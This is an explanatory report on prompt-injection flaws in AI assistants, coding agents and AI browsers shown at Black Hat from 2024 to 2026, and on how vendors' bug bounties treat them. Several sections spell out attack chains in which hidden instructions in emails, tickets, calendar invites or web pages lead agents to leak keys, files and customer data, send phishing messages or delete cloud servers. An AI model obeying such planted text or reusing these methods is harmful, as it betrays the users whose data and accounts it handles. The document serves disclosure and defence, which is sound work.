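# Disputes over AI vulnerabilities disclosed at Black Hat

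## Prompt injection and the rules for reporting it

Black Hat is a computer security conference held in Las Vegas each August, where researchers demonstrate flaws they have found in widely used products. Speakers commit to a date well in advance, so a company that learns of a flaw in spring also knows when it will become public. If the fix isn't ready by then, the company must either persuade the speaker to hold back details or let the talk go ahead while customers are still exposed.

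Since 2024, many of these talks have concerned AI assistants and AI agents, which are AI models that can use tools to take actions such as sending messages, opening files or running code. The usual attack is prompt injection, which means getting a model to follow an attacker's instructions. It is "indirect" when the attacker hides the instructions in content that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have patched some of the flaws and paid for reports of some. They have rejected others as intended behaviour or as outside their programmes. Many of the rejections reflect a disagreement about whether a model has a vulnerability if it follows an attacker's instructions.

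### How a hidden instruction takes effect

Suppose Dana uses an assistant that can read her mail, open her files and send messages. A stranger sends her an email containing an instruction, invisible on her screen, to send the stranger one of her private files. Dana never opens the email, but later she asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail.

The software around the model now joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), Dana's request, and the contents of the emails, including the stranger's, in that order. The model receives this text as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. It generates a continuation, which can include a tool call, a line that the software treats as a command to open a file or send a message. If the model follows the hidden instruction, it outputs one call to fetch the file and another to send it. The software carries out both with Dana's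 permissions, so the mail server accepts the message.

Developers label outside content and train models to prefer the user's instructions to those in an email. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence as the content, and the training only makes models more likely to follow the user. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, made this point at a London conference in June 2026, saying that no reliable mechanism enforces a privilege boundary between the system prompt, the user's query and the content that an agent retrieves (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

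SQL injection, an older flaw in websites that pass visitors' text to a database, is a useful contrast to prompt injection. If a site pastes a visitor's text into a database command, an attacker can type characters that the database treats as part of the command. Sending the command and the text separately removes the flaw, which makes it a fix. The database then never runs the text, whatever it contains, and an engineer can confirm this by reading the code.

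Language models have no second channel of that kind. A company can train the model to resist hidden instructions, or add a model-based filter, in which a model judges whether content or an action looks harmful and can be wrong. Both are mitigations, meaning they make an attack rarer, harder or less harmful. The company can also set a hard limit in ordinary program code, such as blocking messages to unknown addresses until Dana approves them. That would stop this theft even if the model fully obeyed the stranger, though the stranger could still try something else. Whether anyone can ever fix prompt injection itself remains in dispute.

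The software developer Simon Willison calls the conditions that make Dana's case so bad the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Under Meta's "rule of two", which builds on this idea, an agent should have at most two of the three in a session without human approval. Fogel considers both ideas helpful for limiting damage but, Poireault reported, warned that researchers have already shown attacks that work with only two. In some attacks, an allow-list (a list of commands approved in advance) even helped the attacker because it already included the commands the agent needed.

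### Deadlines, bounties and scores

Researchers who find a flaw usually report it privately to the company and publish only after it has had time to respond, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Ninety days has been a common allowance, but it is starting to shrink. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's own allowance to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting on 1 January 2027. Anthropic reasons that models can now help write the repair, and that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the allowance stays at seven days.

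Those deadlines cover flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software. The company sets no equivalent deadline for flaws that researchers find in its own products. In its bounty policy of 7 May 2026, Anthropic affirms researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation first. Otherwise, it refers them to the general guidelines of HackerOne, which hosts the programme.

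A vulnerability disclosure programme is a company's formal channel for receiving flaw reports, with or without payment. A bug bounty is a programme that pays, but only for flaws within its written scope, so much of the money and recognition depends on how the company words that scope. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly addressed AI security. Among those that did, 71% accepted prompt injection, 91% accepted flaws defined by the security goal they violate, and 27% accepted jailbreaks, in which users write prompts that bypass a model's safety rules.

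CVE identifiers and CVSS scores also matter to customers. A CVE is a public identifier for one specific vulnerability, which lets customers track it and its fix. Companies do not issue one for everything they repair, and some have fixed flaws in AI products, or paid bounties for them, without any public notice. CVSS is a standard score from 0 to 10 for how severe a vulnerability is. An analyst calculates it from factors such as whether the attacker needs an account, whether the victim has to do anything, and how much data the attacker could read or alter. CVSS fits AI a little awkwardly, because one factor, attack complexity, can only be rated low or high, and neither rating clearly describes an attack that works when a model follows a hidden instruction four times in ten.

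### Dana's email under four sets of rules

Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program, launched on 6 October 2025, pays for what an attack achieves, regardless of the technique. Prompt injections are out of scope, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Yet Google's own examples of qualifying bugs, as listed in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, include a prompt injection that summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. An injection can earn a lot if it takes a victim's data or changes a victim's account, but nothing if it only makes the assistant write something silly.

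Dana's case therefore fits the rules almost exactly, and only the size of the reward is in doubt. Google counts Gmail and Drive among its flagship products, for which SecurityWeek gives maximum rewards of $15,000 for stealing sensitive data and $20,000 for modifying a victim's account or data. Sending a message in Dana's name arguably does both, and a single panel awards the highest amount that applies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that multipliers can raise a reward to $30,000, and that reporters must verify their findings and demonstrate a clear in-scope threat. Google's launch announcement set no minimum success rate, so it is unclear how the panel would treat an injection that works one time in five. Typical payments are well below the maximum. At one Google hacking event for AI products, researchers earned $400,000 for 70 valid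 reports, or about $5,700 each, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on 7 April 2026, states much the same rule more plainly. It excludes prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone except the attacker. This doesn't exclude Dana's case, because the attack affects her and she isn't the attacker. Awards range from $250 to $30,000, with the highest for conventional flaws such as code injection. Awards for "inference manipulation", the category that contains prompt injection, are capped at $8,000. Those for "information disclosure" are capped at $12,000, and a report that fits both categories earns the higher award.

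How much of that a researcher would get depends on severity. Microsoft (2023) created a separate severity scale for AI flaws so that its engineers and outside researchers could discuss impact in the same terms. A November 2024 version rates prompt injection Critical if the attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no user interaction. Dana's request for a summary sets off the attack, but security researchers would normally still call it zero-click because she doesn't open or click anything the attacker supplied. If Microsoft counted her request as interaction and lowered the rating to Important, the ceilings would halve to $4,000 and $6,000.

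Dana's eligibility for a bounty also depends on which account Dana was using. The standing Copilot bounty covers personal accounts. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works with an employer's mail and documents, Microsoft ran a bounty only from 17 February to 18 March 2026, and only for participants in a live hacking event. Someone who reports the theft of a company file today may still receive an award under Microsoft's Standard Award Policy, which covers reports outside a particular programme, but is not guaranteed one. Both sets of Copilot rules require that the flaw reproduce on the latest, fully patched version. That requirement is sensible for installed software but harsher for a hosted assistant, because Microsoft can change the assistant between the researcher's demonstration and its own attempt to reproduce the flaw.

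OpenAI has two bounty programmes. The security bounty opened in April 2023 with awards of $200 to $20,000, according to Techopedia. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a safety bounty for problems that may not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. Its first category nearly describes Dana's email, since it covers cases where an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it take a harmful action or leak sensitive information. The safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, and staff can move reports between the two programmes. The launch announcement has no payment table. *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty* (2026), a guide by the marketing company Digital Applied, gives a maximum of $100,000 but doesn't make clear which programme it applies to, so that figure deserves some caution.

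OpenAI is the only one of the four to publish a required success rate. The hijack must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. This rule is practical because staff have to see the attack work, but it is a poor measure of danger. Suppose the stranger's email works one time in ten and goes to twenty people at Dana's firm who all use the same assistant. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, yet the report would still fall outside the rule. OpenAI also set no number of attempts, so luck could decide a borderline case. With ten attempts, an attack whose true success rate is 40% would succeed at least five times about 37% of the time.

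Anthropic's rules are the hardest to apply. The policy of 7 May 2026 does not mention prompt injection. Anthropic describes the bounty as a search for vulnerabilities in its "infrastructure and code" and excludes issues related to "model content and responses", giving jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations as examples. Dana's loss began with a model's response and ended with a stolen file, so one could argue either that it is covered or that it is excluded. Reporters must supply reproducible steps and a working proof of concept, but they do not have to show a particular success rate. The only payment figure in the policy is $100, for some discretionary awards, such as those for reports that lead only to a change in the documentation.

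Anthropic's notes on Claude Code, its coding agent, give some hints of its thinking. The company treats ways around the agent's permission prompt for running commands as vulnerabilities, but warns that it will probably close new reports as duplicates while it works on a broader repair. Users who switch on automatic acceptance of file edits, however, are responsible if other software then runs an edited file. By that logic, it might matter whether Dana had allowed her assistant to send mail without asking her. Anthropic has also closed its separate disclosure programme and now sends all reports to the bounty. It has paid for jailbreaks elsewhere. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks, but the user carries out those attacks, while the attack on Dana comes from a stranger.

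### Reasons for the exclusions, and objections

Google has given the fullest explanation of its rules. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) argue that complaints about a model's content should go through the product's feedback button, because it records the model version and the user's context, which safety teams need for diagnosis and long-term retraining. This is convincing for rude or false answers, but it is a weaker reason to exclude anything from a bounty, since Microsoft gets similar information by asking bounty hunters to include the conversation ID in their reports.

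An older and deeper dispute is over whether prompt injection counts as a security vulnerability. A March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguished security vulnerabilities, where a loophole requires a fix, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features" and call for protections against exploitation at scale. Dana's assistant is useful because it reads her mail and acts on what it finds, and nobody wants Google to remove that ability. Piao and colleagues, who took the title of their study from that passage of the rules, set out the opposing view that the test is whether someone has violated a security property, so a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. Fogel's account of agents strengthens their side, because a successful injection, which used to produce a bad answer,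 can now set off a chain of real actions.

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have largely accepted the outcome-based view when a researcher demonstrates theft. They still exclude weaknesses that have no victim, and they have the better practical case for doing so, because their staff must pick out the reports that matter from a growing number that do not. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) described in October how Google stopped taking product vulnerability reports in its open-source bounty after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid. Requiring proof of harm lets staff sort reports with little effort. It does create some work for researchers, who must demonstrate harm to another user without touching another user's data, and so have to use test accounts for both attacker and victim.

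A harder problem is whether to count prompt injection as one flaw or many, since bounties pay for separate, previously unknown flaws. Google (2023) made issues it already knew about ineligible for reward. Microsoft may refuse categories of flaw for which it is investigating broad mitigations, and Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. A company that treats prompt injection as a single known issue can reject every new route from an email to a private file as a duplicate, while one that treats each route as new may keep paying indefinitely for a weakness it cannot remove. None of the four has published a rule for choosing between these approaches.

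## Assistants connected to company data, 2024 and 2025

In August 2024 Michael Bargury gave two Black Hat talks about Microsoft's Copilot products. Bargury, a former Microsoft security architect, had co-founded Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents and so benefits from concern about their security. One talk covered Copilot Studio, which lets customers build their own assistants without writing code, and the other covered Microsoft 365 Copilot, a ready-made assistant that searches an employee's mail, files and meetings.

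### The Copilot talks of 2024

Much of the trouble with Copilot Studio came from its default settings. Many assistants would talk to anyone on the internet without a login, according to Dark Reading's *Creating Insecure AI Assistants With Microsoft Copilot Studio Is Easy* (2024), and Bargury said that a web search had turned up tens of thousands of open ones. An assistant could also run with the credentials of the employee who built it, so a stranger chatting with it used that employee's access. Zenity (2024) noted that this was the default for many months. Bargury said that Microsoft had fixed these problems and given administrators new controls, including one that stops staff from sharing assistants publicly. But PC Gamer pointed out that the new defaults did not apply to existing assistants, so customers had to find and close those themselves.

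The talk on Microsoft 365 Copilot was about prompt injection itself. *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’* (Lazzaro, 2024) described five demonstrations. Several required the attacker to have already taken over an employee's account, after which Copilot sped up the search for secrets or wrote phishing emails in the employee's style. Others needed only an email from outside. An attacker could email their own bank details as a supplier's, and Copilot would repeat them when an employee asked how to pay that supplier. In one version, Copilot still cited a genuine company file as its source, which would fool a fairly careful reader. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024) included another demonstration, in which Copilot found sensitive data and leaked it through Bing searches.

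Microsoft didn't dispute any of this. Its head of AI incident detection and response told Wired that the company appreciated Bargury's work and was working with him to address the vulnerabilities. Schwartz (2024), in *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*, quoted Bargury as saying that he had found ten security mechanisms inside Copilot and that Microsoft's people were "working really hard". Microsoft had also released Prompt Shields that year, a model-based filter that looks for instructions embedded in outside content. Bargury objected that a single, well-aimed message could still get past all of these defenses.

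### AgentFlayer

Bargury returned to Black Hat on 6 August 2025 with a Zenity colleague, Tamir Ishay Sharbat, to present AgentFlayer, Zenity's name for a set of attacks on six products. Bargury's newsletter, *Pwn the Enterprise*, listed how each company had responded.

**ChatGPT connectors.** A connector lets ChatGPT search a user's accounts elsewhere, such as Google Drive. In the attack described in Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* post on connectors, the victim uploads a document containing invisible instructions and asks for a summary. ChatGPT instead searches the victim's Drive for API keys, the passwords that programs use, and leaks them through the web address of an image it displays. Zenity calls this attack zero-click, which is questionable if the victim has to upload the attacker's file. The label better fits the version described in The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats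 from zero-click and one-click exploits* (2025). In that version, the attacker shares the file with the victim's Drive, and an ordinary question about a meeting triggers the attack.

OpenAI already checked image addresses before displaying the images, but Zenity got past the check. OpenAI then blocked the attack and paid a bounty of $1,111. Zenity did not publish the dates of its report or the patch. Zvika Babo of the security company Radware reported another attack through the connectors in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026). OpenAI has since described a broader safeguard called Safe Url. When it detects that ChatGPT would send information from the conversation to a third party, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer.

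The Copilot Studio case has the fullest public record. Microsoft had promoted a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey built with Copilot Studio. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes building a replica of that agent and emailing it instructions. The replica processed incoming mail automatically, so the attack needed no request from an employee. It mailed back a list of customers and their account managers, then records from the connected customer database. Zenity presents this as the theft of a company's entire customer database. However, the replica's list had only about ten rows, and the agent sent only as many database records as fitted in one email. The demonstration was therefore stronger evidence that the method works than of how much data it could extract. Bargury also counted more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents reachable from the internet, far fewer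 than the tens of thousands found a year earlier. The new defaults may explain the drop, though the two searches may have counted different things.

Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April, 62 days after the report. The company rated the flaw critical and paid $8,000.

Microsoft didn't tell Zenity what it had changed. Sharbat's tests suggested that it had mainly added a classifier to block injected instructions before they reached the agent. If so, the agent would be harder to hijack, but a hijacked agent could still read the customer records and email them to a stranger. That would make the patch a mitigation, although both companies called it a fix. Bargury's own list uses "fixed" to mean only that the injection Zenity used no longer works. Sharbat argued that attackers could reword their instructions until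 something got through, and Bargury made the same point on stage, according to SC Media's *Black Hat* (2025). Their argument is good, given how such filters work, but Sharbat did not demonstrate a second attack on the patched agent.

**Microsoft 365 Copilot and Gemini.** Bargury reported that the 2024 attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot still worked. An outsider sends an email or a calendar invitation, the victim asks for a summary, and Copilot replies with a phishing link. Zenity's *AgentFlayer* page also lists Teams messages and shared documents as ways in, and the theft of past chats as a possible result. Much the same attacks worked on Google's Gemini, which gave a victim the attacker's bank details in place of a supplier's. Bargury rated these attacks as one-click because the victim still has to follow the link or make the payment.

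Bargury said that for both products the ticket was closed and more than 90 days had passed. Zenity must therefore have reported the attacks by about mid-May 2025, but it gave no exact dates. This was more awkward for Microsoft, which had said a year earlier that it was working with Bargury on these same attacks. Google did respond publicly, telling SecurityWeek for its article *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* that it had recently deployed layered defences that "fix this type of issue", and that attackers rarely used prompt injection in practice. Google didn't say when it had deployed the defences, so both accounts could be true if Zenity ran its tests before then.

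**Salesforce Einstein.** Einstein is the assistant in Salesforce's customer database. Many companies have a public web form or support address that turns each message into a case in that database, and Zenity found hundreds of these forms. An attacker uses a form to submit several cases containing instructions. When an employee asks Einstein about open cases and then asks a follow-up question, Einstein changes every customer contact's email address to one the attacker controls, so the company's messages to customers go to the attacker.

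Salesforce had anticipated this kind of attack. When Einstein searches for records, ordinary code displays the results directly on the screen without passing them to the model. Zenity admitted that this hard limit seemed to rule out indirect injection. However, Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* explains that the records stayed in the conversation, so the limit did not cover follow-up questions.

Zenity and Salesforce give different accounts of how Salesforce responded to the flaw. Zenity reported it by about mid-May 2025. Salesforce replied that its engineers already knew of the problem and were working on it. It added that it does not give timelines for fixes and was closing the case. Zenity told SecurityWeek that this was a "won't fix", which is not a fair summary of the reply. Salesforce says it fixed the specific issue on 11 July, almost four weeks before the talk. Zenity Labs wrote in an undated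 post that the attack still worked. The post may be older than the fix, or Zenity may never have heard about the fix because Salesforce had closed the case.

**Cursor with Jira.** Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Jira is a system for tracking work as tickets. Developers connect the two through an MCP server, a program that gives a model access to an outside service using the Model Context Protocol standard. Some companies automatically copy customers' support emails into Jira, so a stranger can create a ticket. In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* post on Jira, a developer asks Cursor to deal with a malicious ticket, and the agent collects secret keys from the project and sends them out. Cursor refused the first malicious tickets but obeyed later ones. The attack works without further approval only if the developer has turned on auto-run. Zenity also got Cursor to find cloud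 credentials elsewhere on the computer. Zenity had turned auto-run off for that test as a precaution, so the agent prepared to send the credentials but did not send them.

Zenity reported this on 27 June 2025. Cursor's team replied three days later that it was "a known issue" and that users should review each MCP server before installing it and use only those that access trusted content. The team announced no patch in its reply.

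Zenity also said that several vendors had declined to act because their products were working as intended, but it did not name them. SecurityWeek reported that, according to Zenity, every flaw except those in ChatGPT and Copilot Studio was a "won't fix", which leaves Microsoft (for Microsoft 365 Copilot), Google, Salesforce and Cursor. None of them called the behaviour intended in a public reply. Cursor came closest, but it described the problem as a serious risk. Google or Microsoft may have called the behaviour intended in private, but a closed ticket alone doesn't show that.

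### The calendar invitations

Google responded differently to another set of Gemini attacks. At the same conference, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair presented *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), in which they hid instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. The victim only had to ask Gemini an ordinary question, such as what was on the calendar, to trigger them. The study covers 14 attack scenarios, including phishing, stealing data, streaming video of the victim and controlling devices in the victim's home.

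The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical. They used their own framework, which considers how practical an attack is and how much harm it would do, so another team might have rated the threats differently. They told Google in February 2025. Before the talk, Google made Gemini ask for confirmation before more sensitive actions, tightened its handling of suspicious links, and added classifiers to detect injected instructions. The researchers then estimated that such measures could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

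Within the same few months, Google closed Zenity's ticket and made the calendar study a priority, although both involved invitations sent to Gemini users. The most likely reason is that in Zenity's demonstrations Gemini gave bad advice and the victim acted on it, while in the calendar study Gemini itself could open the windows. This fits the outcome-based bounty rules that Google published that October. But this distinction undervalues Zenity's example, because a company that pays a large invoice into the wrong account has lost more than someone whose windows open unexpectedly.

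### Who has to secure the agent

Aim Labs, the research team of another security company, blamed the makers, arguing that the big companies' tools for building agents lack adequate guardrails and leave customers to manage the danger. The Copilot Studio defaults of 2024 support this view, because Microsoft could protect every new assistant with one change, but each customer had to find its own older ones. Customers also can't change some safeguards themselves, such as the check that ChatGPT runs on image addresses or the rules for what Einstein's model keeps in a conversation.

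Zenity readily acknowledges that customers' choices matter too. Sharbat criticised McKinsey for letting any email trigger its agent and advised companies to list the exact addresses allowed to do so. That is good advice for an agent that serves employees, but of little use in customer service, where strangers must be able to write to the inbox. The Einstein attack likewise worked only if an administrator had allowed the assistant to edit customer contacts. Salesforce supplies that action ready-made, and an administrator can add it in two clicks.

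Cursor's advice is harder to defend. A careful developer could review the Jira server and approve it, because Jira is a reputable product and most tickets come from colleagues. The danger comes from a support system elsewhere in the company that copies customers' emails into Jira, and the developer may not know it exists. Cursor also recommended listing sensitive project files for the agent to ignore, but only to protect secrets stored in the project. Zenity considers this worthwhile but not a guarantee, and it had also reached credentials outside the project. Rebecca Lynch of Nvidia, who spoke at the same conference, got a similar response when she reported other problems to Cursor's makers. SC Media reported that they added some optional safeguards but did not mitigate the problems themselves.

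Yet Cursor's team did fix, in version 1.3, a flaw that Aim Labs reported that summer. Abu (2025), in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, showed that an injection could rewrite one of Cursor's configuration files and so run the attacker's commands on the developer's computer. The flaw received a CVE and a severity score of 8.6. The difference is probably that engineers can stop an agent from silently changing its own configuration without making it less useful, whereas the Jira attack relied on the agent reading tickets and files, which developers want it to do.

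After the talk, Salesforce made its agents ask for confirmation more often before they carry out its standard actions, and in its *Security Advisories* it recommended that customers add the same step to their own sensitive actions. This division of work seems reasonable, since Salesforce can't know what every customer's custom action does, but it leaves customers with plenty to do. When another team found a flaw called ForcedLeak, which involved public forms for sales enquiries, Salesforce supplied a patch that restricts agents to trusted web addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* also advised customers to search their existing records for suspicious submissions. Another weakness of confirmation is that people get tired of it, and Zenity found auto-run common among Cursor users for that reason.

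Bargury wants companies to rely less on training and filters, which he calls soft boundaries, and more on hard limits. Microsoft 365 Copilot had one such limit that ChatGPT lacked. It did not display images from web addresses written by the model, which blocked the method Zenity used to steal the API keys. But Zenity Labs concedes that hard limits make agents less useful, and says vendors have been removing them one by one under pressure to win customers.

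## AI browsers hijacked by ordinary web content, 2026

An AI browser includes an agent that can read web pages, fill in forms and click buttons for the user. It usually works in the user's session, which is already logged in to email, shopping and work accounts. On 5 August 2026, Bargury and his Zenity colleague Stav Cohen showed a Black Hat audience how outsiders could hijack five such products: OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Google's Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge.

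Zenity named the attacks PleaseFix, after ClickFix, a scam in which a fake error message persuades someone to paste a harmful command into their own computer, but in PleaseFix the attacker only has to persuade the agent. Antipov (2026) reported in *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?* that Zenity had found about twenty problems, including ways to reach files, password managers and browsing history.

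### The same-origin policy

Since 1995, browsers have enforced a rule called the same-origin policy, which stops code from one origin (roughly, one website) from reading pages from another. If Dana has her bank open in one tab and a malicious page in another, the malicious page's code can't see her balance.

For years attackers could partly get round the same-origin policy with cross-site request forgery. The malicious page couldn't read the bank's page, but it could make Dana's browser send the bank a request, such as one to transfer money, and the browser would attach the cookie showing that she was logged in. Websites responded by putting a secret value in their forms and rejecting any request that lacked it. That defence depends on the same-origin policy, which stops the malicious page from reading the secret in the bank's form.

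An agent bypasses both protections without breaking either. When it reads the malicious page, the text enters the model's context. If the model follows the instructions there, the agent opens the bank's tab, then fills in and submits the real form, which includes the secret value. No code crosses between the sites, and the bank receives a normal request from Dana's browser. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the same route in general terms, with data flowing from websites into the chat and from the chat into other websites.

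A team at the University of Washington had found this weakness before Zenity's talk. In April 2026 it reported that four of the seven AI browsers it studied gave attackers ways round the same-origin policy. On Atlas the team ran a working attack in which a website embedded in another stole information from it, as if an advert had read the emails displayed around it. In Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome and Comet, the team found conditions for similar attacks. Some agents also mixed information from different sites in their long-term memory, so an agent might resist an instruction on a web page but follow it later, when it no longer had a record of where the instruction came from.

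Microsoft helped fund this research with gifts, and its browser, Edge, was not among the four. The omission matters because Zenity did manage to attack Edge, but neither the gifts nor the omission casts much doubt on a working attack against Atlas. OpenAI and Perplexity declined the team's report, and Anthropic didn't respond. The researchers described good exchanges with Google and Microsoft.

### The attacks and the companies' answers

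Zenity told all five companies about its own findings before the talk, and their responses varied a great deal.

| Browser | Date of report | Company's answer | Position since |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | 11 January 2026 | OpenAI acknowledged the risk on 17 February | OpenAI says it later strengthened Atlas, which it scheduled to close on 9 August |
| Claude in Chrome | 27 December 2025 and 12 January 2026 | On 27 January, Anthropic closed the first report as "informative" and ruled the second ineligible | Zenity said in August that the flaws remained |
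| Comet | 22 October 2025 | Perplexity blocked access to local files in January 2026, and issued another fix in February after a bypass | Zenity lists two bypasses in all and doesn't date the second |
| Gemini in Chrome | Zenity gives no date | Zenity gives no answer from Google | Unknown |
| Copilot in Edge | Zenity gives no date | Zenity gives no answer from Microsoft | Unknown |

The attack in Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* begins with a comment under a popular post on X. A user asks Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread, but Atlas follows the attacker's link, opens WhatsApp in the browser and sends a phishing message to all of the user's contacts. In another version, Atlas puts a tablet in the user's Amazon basket, changes the delivery address to the attacker's and gets the order placed.

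OpenAI took 37 days to acknowledge the report, then wrote of "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments". Zenity Labs said in August that there was no patch, and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also described the findings as unpatched. But according to Antipov, OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas after the report and extended the same measures to the browser functions of the ChatGPT app. Both accounts could be true if the new measures reduced the risk without fixing the flaw. Zenity Labs didn't say when it had last run the attack.

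OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August, four days after the talk, as the date Atlas would stop working. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) had reported the closure on 10 July, almost four weeks before the talk, as part of a product reshuffle. OpenAI was moving the browsing agent into its ChatGPT desktop app, so the ability that Zenity had abused would remain after Atlas closed.

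Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack on Claude that needed a single email. When a user asked Claude to summarise recent messages, the agent ran the attacker's code in the browser. The code copied the user's Gmail inbox, shared every file in their Google Drive with the attacker, and took over their Slack, X and Claude accounts by intercepting emailed login and reset codes. The attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting. For the Drive theft, however, the user had to approve a plan that included Google Drive, so "zero-click" slightly overstates that part.

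HackerOne labels a report "informative" when it is useful but calls for no immediate fix. Judging by its title, Zenity's first report showed that a hidden instruction could make Claude run code on any website, and the second, sent 16 days later, added the account takeovers. HackerOne closed the second report the next day as a duplicate, before Anthropic ruled it ineligible. Calling it a duplicate is defensible if both reports had the same underlying cause, but it's harder to defend that Zenity supplied proof of serious harm and got neither a reward nor a fix. More than seven months passed between the first report and the talk.

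Perplexity did the most to fix the flaws. When a user asked its Comet browser to accept an attacker's calendar invitation, the agent would read files on the user's computer and send them out. The attack could also take over an unlocked 1Password vault, which holds the passwords for the user's other accounts. According to Zenity's March 2026 announcement of the findings, 1Password said the cause lay in Perplexity's browser. Perplexity added a hard limit that blocked the agent from opening local files. Particle.news' *Zenity Labs Details ‘PleaseFix’ Flaws in Agentic Browsers* mentions an initial fix in January, and CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities* dates the final one to February. By 13 February, 114 days after the report, Zenity had confirmed that the attacks no longer worked, according to Hackread's *PleaseFix Flaw Lets Hackers Access 1Password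 Vault via Comet AI Browser*.

Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, a summary page for the August talk, lists two bypasses of the file block. One of them probably prompted the February fix, but Zenity doesn't say when it found the other or whether Perplexity has fixed it. In June, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that the security company LayerX had bypassed the guardrails of several AI browsers, including Comet and Atlas. So even if the file block now holds, attackers could still hijack Comet that summer.

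One set of attacks on Gemini and Edge went through programs running on the user's computer, such as databases and coding tools, which often trust anything that reaches them from the same machine. Google and Microsoft had both tried to stop their agents from opening such programs, but Zenity says it got past the restrictions quickly. It gained control of the computer through Gemini and corrupted a database through Edge. Zenity also planted false entries in the browsing history, which took one click by either the user or the agent. The agents later treated these entries as facts about the user. Gemini then deleted live servers in the user's Amazon cloud account, and Edge leaked the user's browsing history.

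CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some of the five companies called the behaviour intended functionality, but doesn't identify which ones. Anthropic's closed tickets would fit that description, but so might replies from Google or Microsoft that Zenity has kept private.

### Zenity's commercial interest

In the week of the talk, Zenity, which sells a product for securing AI browsers, announced that it had raised $125 million. Intel Capital, one of its investors, says in *Zenity Raises $125 Million* that the software "deterministically allows, modifies or blocks an action before it occurs". Zenity Labs recommends much the same remedy to browser makers. If the makers can't or won't provide it, their customers have a reason to buy it from Zenity.

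Zenity sells protection from outside the browser, and its claim that nobody can patch these flaws suits that business. Its descriptions of the attacks therefore deserve a close look. In its accounts of the Atlas and Claude attacks, Zenity doesn't say how often the finished versions failed. There is little reason to doubt the attacks themselves, since OpenAI acknowledged the risk, Perplexity changed its product, and the University of Washington team had its own attack working on Atlas.

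### Whether there is a bug to patch

Bargury told CTech, "This is not a bug we can patch away." Zenity Labs argues that an agent's purpose is to read content and act on it, so there is no faulty line of code to correct.

This claim has wide support as a statement about models. In December 2025 OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has given a similar warning. Schneier (2025), in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, goes further, writing that there is no way to block these attacks as a class without new fundamental science of language models. At the same Black Hat, the security researcher Artem Chaikin presented attacks on Comet, Atlas and Opera's AI browser. The security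 company Aviatrix, summarising the talk, said the browsers remained vulnerable despite instructions in the system prompt, labels on outside content and requests for the user's approval.

Zenity's wording somewhat weakens its own case, though. In the talk abstract *PleaseFix*, Bargury (2026) calls the browsers' powers "design choices, not vulnerabilities" and a few lines later announces a new vulnerability class. Anthropic could quote the first phrase to defend closing the reports. Zenity would do better to argue that a design choice can also be a vulnerability. Cross-site request forgery resulted from the way browsers were designed to send cookies, and people still treated it as a problem to fix.

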